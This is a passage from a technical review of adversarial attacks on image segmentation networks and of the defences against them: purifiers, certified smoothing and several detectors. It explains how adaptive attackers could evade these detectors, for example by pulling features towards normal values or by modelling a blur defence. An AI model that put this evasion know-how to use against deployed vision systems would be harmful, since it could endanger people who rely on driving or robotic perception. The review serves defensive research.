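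Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained network may make it less robust. Lee and Kim put one in front of a robust classifier that scored 69.0% under attack. The score fell to 58.2% with noise up to step 100 and to 53.0% with noise up to step 200. Nobody in these studies tried the combination on segmentation, but a developer shouldn't assume that a purifier would make a PIR-AT network more robust.

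A transfer attacker could download a public diffusion model and place it in front of their surrogate. None of these studies tested FSPGD or GenSeg against a purifier, with or without this adaptation.

### A guarantee within a small radius

Randomised smoothing doesn't depend on finding the strongest attack. Belousov and colleagues describe it as adding Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, running the network on each copy and taking a majority vote. Denoised smoothing first cleans each noisy copy, for example with a diffusion model. In segmentation, the vote is separate for each pixel.

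Suppose the network labels a pixel "person" with probability $p$ when the noise has standard deviation σ. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of "person" to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared colour changes. "Person" keeps its majority as long as the norm is below the certified radius:

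$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 colour scale and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

The guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, regardless of whether the attacker used the logits or a feature map, had the network's weights, or knew about the defence. Feature-guided perturbations therefore need no separate test. However, the guarantee only means that the vote stays the same, so a pixel that was misclassified before the attack can stay misclassified. It also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the developer estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies.

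The difficulty is the size of the radius. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If each changes by 8/255, the ℓ2 norm is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{786{,}432} \approx 27.8$$

Certified radii are usually below 1. A radius of 0.5 would cover a change of 8/255 in only 254 of the 786,432 values, whereas a feature-guided attack with that budget may change nearly all of them.

The guaranteed radius grows slowly with the number of noisy copies, and segmentation makes the statistics harder because the label map has 262,144 pixels. Keeping the chance of any false guarantee below 0.1% with a simple correction limits each pixel's error probability to about 4 in a billion. If all of 100 noisy copies agree on a pixel's label, the developer can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.82, which gives a radius of 0.93σ. If all of a thousand copies agree, the radius is 2.07σ. Even with a thousand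 copies, a radius of 27.8 would require a σ of more than 13, or noise 13 times as large as the full range from black to white.

The high-noise cleaning in Belousov and colleagues' experiments corresponds to a σ of about 1 and already lowered mIoU by 18 points. Their perturbations, at 3/255 on images of 224 by 224 pixels, could have an ℓ2 norm of up to 4.6, more than twice the radius that could be certified at that noise level even if a thousand noisy copies all agreed. The network's score of 52.4 under attack is therefore a test result without a guarantee. Many pixels would get a smaller radius or none, especially along outlines and on small objects, where the noisy copies are most likely to disagree.

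## How detectors look for perturbed images

A detector flags an image as perturbed or lets it pass, but doesn't try to repair the label map. The rest of the system can then reject the output for a flagged image. The detector computes a score from the image or from the network's features or output, and compares that score with a threshold.

The detection rate is the share of perturbed images that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that do. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates. Some studies avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUC, which is the probability that a random perturbed image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

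False alarms matter because attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is perturbed, and a detector flags every perturbed image but also 5% of clean ones. In 100,000 images, it raises 100 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

### Comparing overlapping crops

The first detector for segmentation compares the labels that the same pixels get in two overlapping crops. Xiao, Deng and colleagues describe it in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*. They found that a perturbation loses some of its effect when the network processes only part of the image, whereas the labels of a clean image change little.

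The detector picks a random crop of 512 by 512 pixels and a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so the crops share 77% to 88% of their area. It segments both, computes the mIoU between the two sets of labels in the shared area, and averages this over $K$ pairs of crops. If the average is low, the detector flags the image as perturbed.

For example, two 5 by 5 pixel crops share 16 pixels if the second is shifted one pixel right and one pixel down.

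| Shared pixels | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| "Road" in both crops | 11 | 6 |
| "Person" in both crops | 4 | 2 |
| "Road" in the first, "person" in the second | 1 | 5 |
| "Person" in the first, "road" in the second | 0 | 3 |
| Road IoU | 11/12 = 0.92 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| Person IoU | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Consistency score | 0.86 | 0.31 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the detector would flag only the perturbed image. Computing the score doesn't require the correct labels, which a deployed system wouldn't have. But if the model had labelled all 16 pixels "road" in both crops, the score would be a perfect 1 even if the picture contained a pedestrian.

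On Cityscapes, Xiao and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score they saw on clean images, which by construction gives no false alarms on those images. On BDD100K, a set of driving videos, they chose a threshold that accepts more than 95% of clean images. (The appendix gives the false-alarm rate there as 95%, presumably a slip for 5%.)

The tests used two output-guided attacks, Houdini and DAG (Xie et al.), which forced the network to output an unrelated label map, such as a picture of Hello Kitty or a street without cars. Detection AUC against Houdini on Cityscapes was between 0.92 and 0.97 with one pair of crops. With five pairs, it was 1.00 against both attacks.

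In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the detection method but not which crops the detector will draw. At each iteration, the attack draws its own random crops and pushes the predictions for both the crops and the whole image towards the false label map. It was allowed about 300 iterations, three times as many as the ordinary attack needed on average. The root-mean-square change could reach 0.06, or about 15 on the 0–255 scale, more than any attack limited to 8/255 can produce. With at least five pairs of crops, the AUC on Cityscapes stayed at 0.99 or above. The lowest value on BDD100K with crops of a fixed size was 0.93.

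A simpler detector, which compares the labels before and after blurring the image, did almost as well in the ordinary test. An adaptive attacker only had to add the same blur as an extra layer in front of the network. This reduced the detector's AUC to 0 in several cases, meaning that every perturbed image got a less suspicious score than every clean one.

Xiao and colleagues credit the randomness of the crops for the difference. Randomness also made diffusion purifiers look stronger than they were, so a longer attack might do better. The attacks in the paper were also difficult, because each had to impose an unrelated picture on the whole scene and on every crop. The paper doesn't test attacks with smaller aims, such as hiding a pedestrian. These can leave most of the labels correct, and correct labels tend to agree between crops.

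The amount of computation depends on $K$. A Cityscapes image covers the area of eight crops, so five pairs take about 1.25 times as much computation as segmenting the image once, and 50 pairs take 12.5 times as much.

### Uncertainty in the output

A cheaper approach uses only the class probabilities from one ordinary run of the network. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, measured the network's uncertainty at each pixel by its entropy. With $p_y$ as the probability of class $y$ and $|C|$ as the number of classes, the normalised version is

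$$E = -\frac{1}{\log |C|}\sum_{y} p_y \log p_y$$

A pixel's normalized entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if all classes are equally likely. With 19 classes, a pixel that is 95% "road" and 5% "person" has a normalized entropy of 0.07, and an even split between the two gives 0.24.

Maag and Fischer describe each image by its mean entropy, the means of two similar measures, and the mean probability of each class, which makes 22 numbers for a Cityscapes image. Their simplest detector puts a threshold on the mean entropy alone. Two others learn the normal range of the 22 numbers from clean images and flag outliers. A fourth, a logistic regression, also trains on perturbed images, but only on those from one weak attack with a budget of 2/255, so the test shows whether it recognises other attacks.

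The test attacks included FGSM and its iterative version, I-FGSM, each at strengths of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, as well as visible patches and universal perturbations. One universal perturbation removes pedestrians from the label map and leaves the rest unchanged. Although this perturbation changed few labels, the logistic regression separated images containing it from clean ones with up to 96.9% accuracy. For attacks that push each pixel towards its least likely class, the best accuracy was above 80% on every network.

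The detectors did worst on untargeted I-FGSM, which raises the loss, even though at 16/255 this attack caused the network to mislabel 81% of the pixels on VOC. The network typically assigned large areas to a few wrong classes with high confidence. This made average entropy lower than on clean images, so a detector that treats only high entropy as suspicious would miss the attack.

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) extended the tests to five networks, including two transformers, and to PGD, DAG and ALMA prox, which searches for very small perturbations. They also fed the whole entropy map into a small convolutional network. The detectors were again weak against untargeted I-FGSM on DeepLabv3+. When the attacks targeted a specific false street scene, the detectors did better against DAG and ALMA prox than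 against PGD, which produced the false scene with fewer uncertain areas.

The transformers were harder to fool, and attacks on them were also harder to detect. On DDRNet, a fast convolutional network, detectors trained only on clean images did better than those trained with examples from one attack, so such examples don't always help detect other attacks.

Maag and colleagues report an average accuracy of 89.4% over all attacks and networks. If clean and perturbed images are equally common in the test, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to about 21%. The reported accuracy is optimistic because each accuracy in the average is the best of 40 thresholds, chosen using the test results. A deployed detector has to use one threshold for attacks that nobody has labelled. The studies also measured detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, and the follow-up found the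 same trends.

Both papers give the attacker full access to the segmentation network but assume the detector stays secret. Neither tests an adaptive attack, although the entropy formula is easy to differentiate and an attacker could add it to the loss.

### Contradictions in a coded output

High entropy can also mean that a scene is hard to label. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions in the output instead. Their network predicts a string of bits at each pixel, and each class has its own codeword. For 19 classes, the code needs 32 bits, and any two codewords differ in exactly 16 of them. A decoder finds the class probabilities that best fit the predicted bits, and the remaining mismatch is the error.

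A four-bit example shows how this error differs from entropy. The codewords are 1111 for road, 1010 for car, 1100 for person and 1001 for sky. If the network predicts 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the prediction is split between road and person, but the error is 0 because the bits are exactly the average of those two codewords. If it predicts 1, 1, 0 and 1, no mixture of the codewords matches the bits. The decoder returns a third each for road, person and sky, with a total error of 1.

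Uncertain pixels in clean images also have larger errors. One version of the detector therefore uses only clean images to learn an error threshold for each combination of confidence and entropy, set so that 85% of pixels with those values fall below it. The image's score is the share of its pixels above their thresholds, which should be near 15% for a clean image. This needs one run of the network, but the developer has to train the segmentation network with the new output.

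Görnhardt and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. They also say that Maag and Fischer's detector generalises poorly to universal perturbations. That is hard to reconcile with the 96.9% result for the universal perturbation that removes pedestrians, though the follow-up study found weaker detection for one that imposes a whole false scene.

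### Statistics of features and images

A detector can also check the features directly, which is closest to what a feature-guided attack changes. Nakka and Salzmann built one to go with their attacks through background regions. From training images, they computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class at every layer, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features normally vary. A feature vector $x$ then gets the score

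$$\max_c \; -(x-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c)$$

One detection score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's features to the nearest class mean. This distance measures a shift in the features relative to their normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a shift of 0.5 from the mean adds 25 to the squared distance in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.25 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1.

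A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers and predicts whether the attack has changed the label at each location. This is useful against indirect attacks, where the car that disappears may be far from the pixels that changed. A second classifier uses the scores summed over all locations to predict whether the image as a whole has been attacked.

The attacks in that study optimise the predicted labels and have no feature loss. FSPGD turns feature vectors away from their clean directions, so it might produce large distances and be easy to catch. But an attack that moved a car's features close to the road's mean would get a normal score, because the formula uses the distance to the nearest class.

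Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, use features more simply. They freeze a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and train only a linear layer on top. The detector should then output "clean" or "perturbed" without a separate statistic or threshold. They say they trained this layer on about 100 classes and then copied two rows of its weights to make the detector, but they don't explain how those rows came to represent clean and perturbed images.

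The paper's results give no evidence that the method works. It reports results only for the FGSM attack, and gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Over ten rounds of training, validation accuracy was always 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which is consistent with a validation set of three images. In most rounds, accuracy was 0.7 and average recall over the two classes was 0.5, which is what a detector scores if it gives every image the same answer.

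The German Aerospace Center tested a detector on much more data. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, ran a DeepLabv3+ that finds ships in satellite images on a small computer of the kind used in drones. They collected three groups of measurements, none of which comes from the encoder's features:

- image statistics, such as texture, frequency content and the error after JPEG compression
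- the mean, maximum and spread of the predicted ship probabilities, along with processing times
- hardware readings, such as temperature, memory use and power draw

They trained a separate classifier for each perturbation and each group, using 10,000 clean and 10,000 perturbed images and holding back 30% for testing. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate, both calculated from their counts.

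| Perturbation | Image statistics | Output and timing | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, about 5/255 | 99.8% / 0.5% | 57.8% / 24.1% | 47.7% / 48.6% |
| PGD, about 26/255 | 100% / 0.2% | 93.9% / 25.0% | 47.4% / 48.2% |
| Random noise | 100% / 0.2% | 51.4% / 46.9% | 48.7% / 48.7% |

The hardware readings were useless for detection. Bouhlal and Brust suspect that background processes drowned out any signal, since the readings covered the whole computer. The image statistics detected attacks almost perfectly, but they detected random noise and blur just as well. They evidently show only that something has altered the image's texture, which a harmless change could also do.

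Each classifier also had to recognise only the perturbation it had trained on, at the same strength. The PGD budget was three times the usual 8/255. The study did not test unfamiliar or adaptive attacks, so the false-alarm rate of 0.5% is weak evidence of how a detector would perform if it had to cover many attacks at once.

### Checking segmentation against depth

When a network has two outputs, a detector can compare those as well. Klingner, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, used a network that predicts both segmentation and depth. The outline of a car should appear in the image as a change of colour, in the label map as a change of class and in the depth map as a jump in distance.

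The detector extracts these edges and computes the structural similarity of each pair: image and labels, image and depth, and labels and depth. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their separate thresholds. On clean images the similarities averaged only 0.21, 0.36 and 0.44, partly because shadows and textures create edges in the image that the outputs shouldn't have. Klingner and colleagues therefore added a training loss that rewards matching edges, which raised the average detection rate for FGSM on Cityscapes from 70% to 75%.

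The detection thresholds are set to give a 5% false-alarm rate on clean validation images. The table shows detection rates in per cent. Strength is the root-mean-square change in pixel values on the 0–255 scale. O-PGD is a version of PGD designed to get past detectors. KITTI is another set of street images.

| Dataset and perturbation | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PGD | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
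| Cityscapes, O-PGD | 11 | 37 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI, PGD | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
| KITTI, O-PGD | 6 | 9 | 26 | 62 | 99 |
| KITTI, random noise | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 |

At strengths 1 and 2 on KITTI, the detector catches barely more PGD images than it would by flagging 5% of all images at random. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD at a strength of 4 or less can do serious damage without being detected. They suggest using robust training to handle small perturbations, so that the network itself has to withstand only strengths up to a limit between 4 and 8. That would suit PIR-AT, which trains at 4/255, but they did not test such a combination.

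The comparison between tasks may matter less than one would expect from the detector's design. Against FGSM on Cityscapes, the full detector averaged 75% over six attack strengths, compared with 73% for comparing only the image and depth edges and 62% for a detector based on the network's highest class probability. The edge check adds almost nothing to the running time. The whole system processes 20 images a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of one false alarm per second.

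In the adaptive test, the attacker damages both outputs while trying to keep the edges consistent. The detector uses the final label map, which has no useful gradient, so the attack uses the class probabilities instead. Aiming for consistent edges made almost no difference to detection. At strength 4 on Cityscapes, the detector caught 84% of the images when PGD attacked both tasks and 83% to 85% when the attack also aimed for consistent edges.

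Klingner and colleagues go too far in concluding that even an attacker with white-box knowledge can't fool the detector. They tried only two weights for the consistency term, 0.01 and 1, and detection rates hardly changed with either, so the term may have been too weak to affect the attack. They don't report whether it made the edges more consistent. O-PGD's failure is better evidence, but it is only one attack.

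### The attacks in these tests

The six studies in the table below tested detection only on output-guided attacks, random noise or simple image changes. The column for feature-guided attacks is therefore empty, and none of the detection rates applies directly to FSPGD, GenSeg or similar attacks. Two of the six studies included an adaptive test.

| Detector | Attacks tested | Feature-guided | Adaptive | False-alarm rate |
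|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping crops, Xiao and colleagues | DAG, Houdini | – | Yes | None on the clean images that set the threshold (Cityscapes); under 5% (BDD100K) |
| Output uncertainty, Maag and Fischer | FGSM, I-FGSM, universal perturbations, patches | – | No | Fixed at 5% for one of three measures |
| Output uncertainty, Maag and colleagues | FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, ALMA prox, DAG, universal perturbations | – | No | Fixed at 5% for one of three measures |
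| Pre-trained ResNet features, Sharawy and colleagues | FGSM | – | No | Not reported |
| Image, output and hardware statistics, Bouhlal and Brust | FGSM, PGD, noise, blur, inverted colours | – | No | 0–0.6% (image), 9–51% (output and timing), 48–51% (hardware) |
| Segmentation and depth edges, Klingner and colleagues | FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, O-PGD, noise | – | Yes | Fixed at 5% |

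## Why feature-guided perturbations are hard to detect

Feature-guided attacks are hard to detect even though they change a network's features a great deal. The detector never sees the original image, and the attacker can choose what the altered features look like and may know how the detector works. There are also theoretical reasons to doubt very strong detection results. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

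None of the detector studies above directly tested FSPGD or GenSeg, so predictions about these attacks are based on their design, classification research and theory.

### No clean image to compare with

*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) measured how far output-guided attacks move the features of five ImageNet classifiers. Each attack aimed for a specific wrong label, such as "banana" for a garbage truck. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features at four depths in each network. It fell with depth, and in the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet it was close to 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees, under PGD and a related attack.

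A shift of this size would be easy to detect by comparison with the clean image, but a deployed system receives only the perturbed one. FSPGD's external loss also requires the clean image, which the attacker already has.

In a video, the previous frame is an unreliable substitute for the clean image. It shows nearly the same scene, but a feature map keeps the layout of the image, so ordinary movement changes it too. If the camera turns slightly and a car moves 32 pixels to the left, the vector at its old location may now describe road. In the toy example with two cars and a patch of road, the cosine similarity at that location would drop from 1 to 0 without any attack.

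A cleaned copy of the image is another possible substitute. But Belousov and colleagues' tests suggest that light cleaning would leave part of a transferable perturbation, while heavy cleaning would remove real objects and make clean images look attacked.

Mikriukov and colleagues also split the feature changes into components and found that different attacks targeting the same wrong class had similar ones, whichever class the image started from. A detector might be able to look for these directions without a clean image for comparison. But an attack targeting "banana" may well use directions that real bananas also produce, and an untargeted attack like FSPGD has no target class whose directions a detector could look for.

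### Pushing features away or pulling them towards another image

Without the original image, a detector can only ask whether the features look normal. The answer depends on the attacker's objective. FSPGD pushes features away from their clean values, and nothing in its loss makes the new values resemble those of a real image. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did the opposite and pulled the features of one photograph towards those of another. If $I_s$ is the source image, $I_g$ the other image, called the guide, and $\phi_k$ the features at layer $k$, the attack solves

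$$\min_{I}\;\|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

One test used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and 100 random pairs of source and guide images, with δ set to 10 on the 0–255 scale. The network never gave the perturbed image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's, although the loss doesn't use labels.

The perturbed images' features also looked ordinary. Across six networks, the perturbed image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% to 91% of cases. Sabour and colleagues then fitted a local statistical model to natural images near the guide in feature space, and the perturbed images fitted it well. Images from a label-guided attack didn't fit the corresponding model around their own nearest neighbour.

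Feature matching nevertheless changed the network's internal state more than the label-guided attack did. In CaffeNet's fifth convolutional layer, the overlap between the units active for the clean and perturbed images was 33% with feature matching and 70% with the label-guided attack. Feature matching would be easier to detect than the label-guided attack if the detector had access to the clean image, but probably harder if it only checked for unusual features.

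Suppose a detector in the toy example measures the distance from car A's vector to the nearest class mean. The class means are (0.98, 0.14) for cars and (0, 1) for road.

| | Pushed away | Pulled towards road |
|---|---|---|
| Car A's vector, originally (1, 0) | (0.60, −0.80) | (0.10, 0.99) |
| Squared distance from its clean value | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| Squared distance from the nearest class mean | 1.03 | 0.01 |

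The vector in the right-hand column has moved further, but its score is about a hundred times lower because it now looks like normal road. Nakka and Salzmann's detector has the same weakness.

The two objectives should disturb other detectors differently as well. The table gives predictions based on how each detector works, not test results.

| What the detector measures | Features pushed away or scattered | Features pulled towards another image |
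|---|---|---|
| Distance from class means | Probably abnormal | Probably normal at the matched layer |
| Agreement between overlapping crops | May fall if the labels break up | May stay high if each crop also resembles the guide |
| Uncertainty of the output | Could rise or fall | Probably close to normal |
| Match between image edges and label edges | Probably poor | Probably poor if the labels follow the guide's layout |

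FSPGD's scattering might help the crop detector. Park and colleagues say the internal loss fragments context, and in their example images the attack breaks up object masks and outlines. Xiao and colleagues found that labels near object boundaries depend on which crop the network processes, even in clean images. A fragmented label map has many more boundaries, so two crops can disagree in more places.

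However, FSPGD perturbations may survive cropping better than the ones Xiao and colleagues tested. Those lost strength under cropping and barely transferred even between networks with the same design and different starting weights. Both weaknesses could come from relying on one network's exact use of context, and FSPGD transfers much better. Running the crop detector on FSPGD images would show which effect is stronger.

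On CaffeNet, feature matching reduced the distance to the guide to 12% of its original value in a late layer, but only to 66% in the second convolutional layer. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the features, those from early layers still resembled the source, while those from late layers resembled the guide. A detector that compares layers might detect this mismatch. Matching was also less reliable on a network fine-tuned for a narrow set of images, so it could be harder on networks trained only on street scenes.

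A perturbation that matches the guide's features on a surrogate model may not match them on the target model. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the perturbed images, but usually not with the guide's label. A detector that uses the target's features may therefore still detect the perturbation, because those features may not resemble those of any natural image.

### Less visible traces in the image

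A detector can also look for unusual texture in the image itself, rather than at the features. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on classifiers that would make this harder. The attack pushes an image's features away from their clean values and towards those of the least similar image in the batch. Another loss term penalises changes to the smooth parts of the image, which confines the perturbation mostly to edges and complex texture.

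They compared the clean and perturbed images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features of a separate network. On ImageNet, the FID was 3.90 for their attack and 45.51 for PGD. Much of this gap comes from the size of the changes, because PGD used a budget of 8/255 and their attack changed colour values by only about a third as much. But the CW attack, whose changes were slightly smaller overall than theirs, had an FID of 12.14, so the placement of the changes matters too.

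Those results come from direct attacks on a known network. When the attack was developed on a surrogate network with a different design and training dataset, it fooled ImageNet classifiers only 17% to 19% of the time, compared with 9% to 10% for random noise. On three commercial image-recognition services, it succeeded 19% to 38% of the time.

An attacker may therefore have to choose between leaving few traces and transferring well. FSPGD limits the size of each change but has no term to make it inconspicuous, and some of the segmentation attacks that transfer best also add more noise than PGD. Detectors based on image statistics might detect such attacks fairly well until the attacker hides the noise. They would still have to distinguish adversarial noise from harmless blur and camera noise, which Bouhlal and Brust's classifiers also detected.

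### Attackers who know about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors for image classifiers, taken from seven papers. Some detectors used a second network trained to recognise perturbed images, some used statistics of the image or the features, and others blurred the image or added randomness. Even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, six of the ten did significantly worse than their developers had believed.

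All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked. Five added no robustness, three added only a little, and the remaining two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner could also evade detectors whose trained weights they didn't know, so keeping the weights secret gives little protection if the attacker knows the method.

They warn that the most obvious way to run an adaptive test often makes a detector look far more robust than it is. This is a reason to be cautious about the adaptive tests by Klingner and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, which covered few attack objectives.

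Detectors that monitor features may be especially vulnerable to feature-guided attackers. These attackers already optimise the features, so they can adjust their objective once they know which feature values the detector classifies as normal. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and it applies most clearly to attackers with access to the target model.

Another type of detector checks whether the predicted scene makes sense. A label map with a boat in the middle of a motorway is suspicious even if every pixel has high confidence. Halmosi and colleagues point out that Cai and colleagues developed attacks that keep the scene plausible and can fool such checks, and that other attacks delete individual objects while leaving the rest of the scene meaningful. For example, a street scene is still plausible when a pedestrian is missing from the label map.

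FSPGD does not control which wrong labels appear, so it would probably produce implausible scenes more often than these attacks. An attacker might avoid this by pulling the pedestrian's features towards those of the surrounding road, but would need to control the target's labels much more precisely than an attacker who only wants to lower mIoU.

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful in practice but are not hard defences, because an attacker can mislead several tasks or models at once. Detectors do hinder attackers who don't know about them. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, two of the ten detectors caught about 98% of attacks by such attackers. This could help against transfer attackers, who often know little about the target system. But on small colour photographs, which the two detectors' developers had not claimed to protect, detecting 70% of attacks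 meant also flagging 40% of clean images.

### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, for image classifiers, detection is closer in difficulty to correct labelling than it seems, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what the image originally showed.

Consider a classifier that can also reject an image. Tramèr calls it robust on a clean image $x$ at distance ε if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within ε of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From this detector, we can construct a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

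1. Run the detector on the incoming image $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts it, use the label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds if $\hat{x}$ is within ε/2 of $x$, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. It might find some other image $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

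$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

The detector is robust at that distance, so its label for $x'$ is correct. The same reasoning appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Using this construction to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier is impractical, because nobody knows an efficient way to search the ball around an image when the detector is a neural network. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. If that's right, a detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built deserves suspicion, even if that classifier would be too slow to use.

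Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much better than the best at the time. One detector had a false-alarm rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks and mislabelled 5% of clean images. Even if these errors never overlap, at least 56% of images are safe. This implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at half the distance, where the best real one had 10%, although the detector's error rates look unremarkable. The most likely explanation for such results is that most of the 14 evaluations used no adaptive attacks.

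The theorem covers classifiers that give one label to each image. The proof seems to carry over to segmentation if we replace "the correct label" with "an acceptable label map", for example one with at least 90% of the pixels right, because the triangle inequality doesn't depend on what counts as acceptable. But Tramèr doesn't prove this version, and it wouldn't cover the usual mIoU, which pools pixels from many images. It is also less clear that data is the main limit on robustness in segmentation than in classification.

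With those reservations, we can apply the check to the crop detector. In the adaptive test on Cityscapes, it almost perfectly separated clean images from perturbed ones with root-mean-square changes of up to about 15 on the 0–255 scale. If this held for every perturbation of that size, there would have to be a segmentation network, though a slow one, that gives acceptable labels under any change of up to about 7.5. The best adversarially trained network that Halmosi and colleagues tested on Cityscapes kept only about 20 mIoU at a budget of 8. It seems more likely that stronger attacks on the crop detector exist than that it implies such a large improvement in robustness.

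Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting every image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. This suggests that progress in adversarial training could also improve detection, since robustness at 4/255 would become detection at 8/255. Applied literally to segmentation, though, the rule would reject almost every street image, because almost all of them have some pixel whose label can change. The detector would have to tolerate some changed pixels, which weakens the guarantee.

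### Rare attacks and false alarms

False alarms add up quickly in video, even if a detector catches 95% of perturbed frames and flags only 1% of clean ones. Most of the segmentation detectors did worse than that. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 is perturbed, the detector would correctly flag about 10 frames an hour and raise about 1,080 false alarms, so less than 1% of its alarms would be real.

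For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Standard test sets are far too small to confirm such a rate. The Cityscapes validation set, for example, has 500 images. A detector that raises no false alarms on 500 independent images could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A rate of 0.6% would mean almost 650 false alarms an hour.

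We can't tell how many feature-guided perturbations a detector would miss at a threshold that strict, because that depends on how much the scores of perturbed and clean images overlap. Feature matching would probably be the worst case for a detector that measures how unusual an image's features are.

A video system could instead wait for five alarms in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, this would nearly eliminate false alarms and still catch 77% of attacks that last five frames. But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a shadow or an unusual truck that causes one false alarm may cause dozens. An attacker could also perturb fewer than five frames at a time.

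False alarms are a smaller problem where attacks are more common. If one in 100 images uploaded to a content filter were perturbed, about half of the same detector's alarms would be real. A person could also check the flagged images before the filter acts on them, which isn't possible in a moving car.
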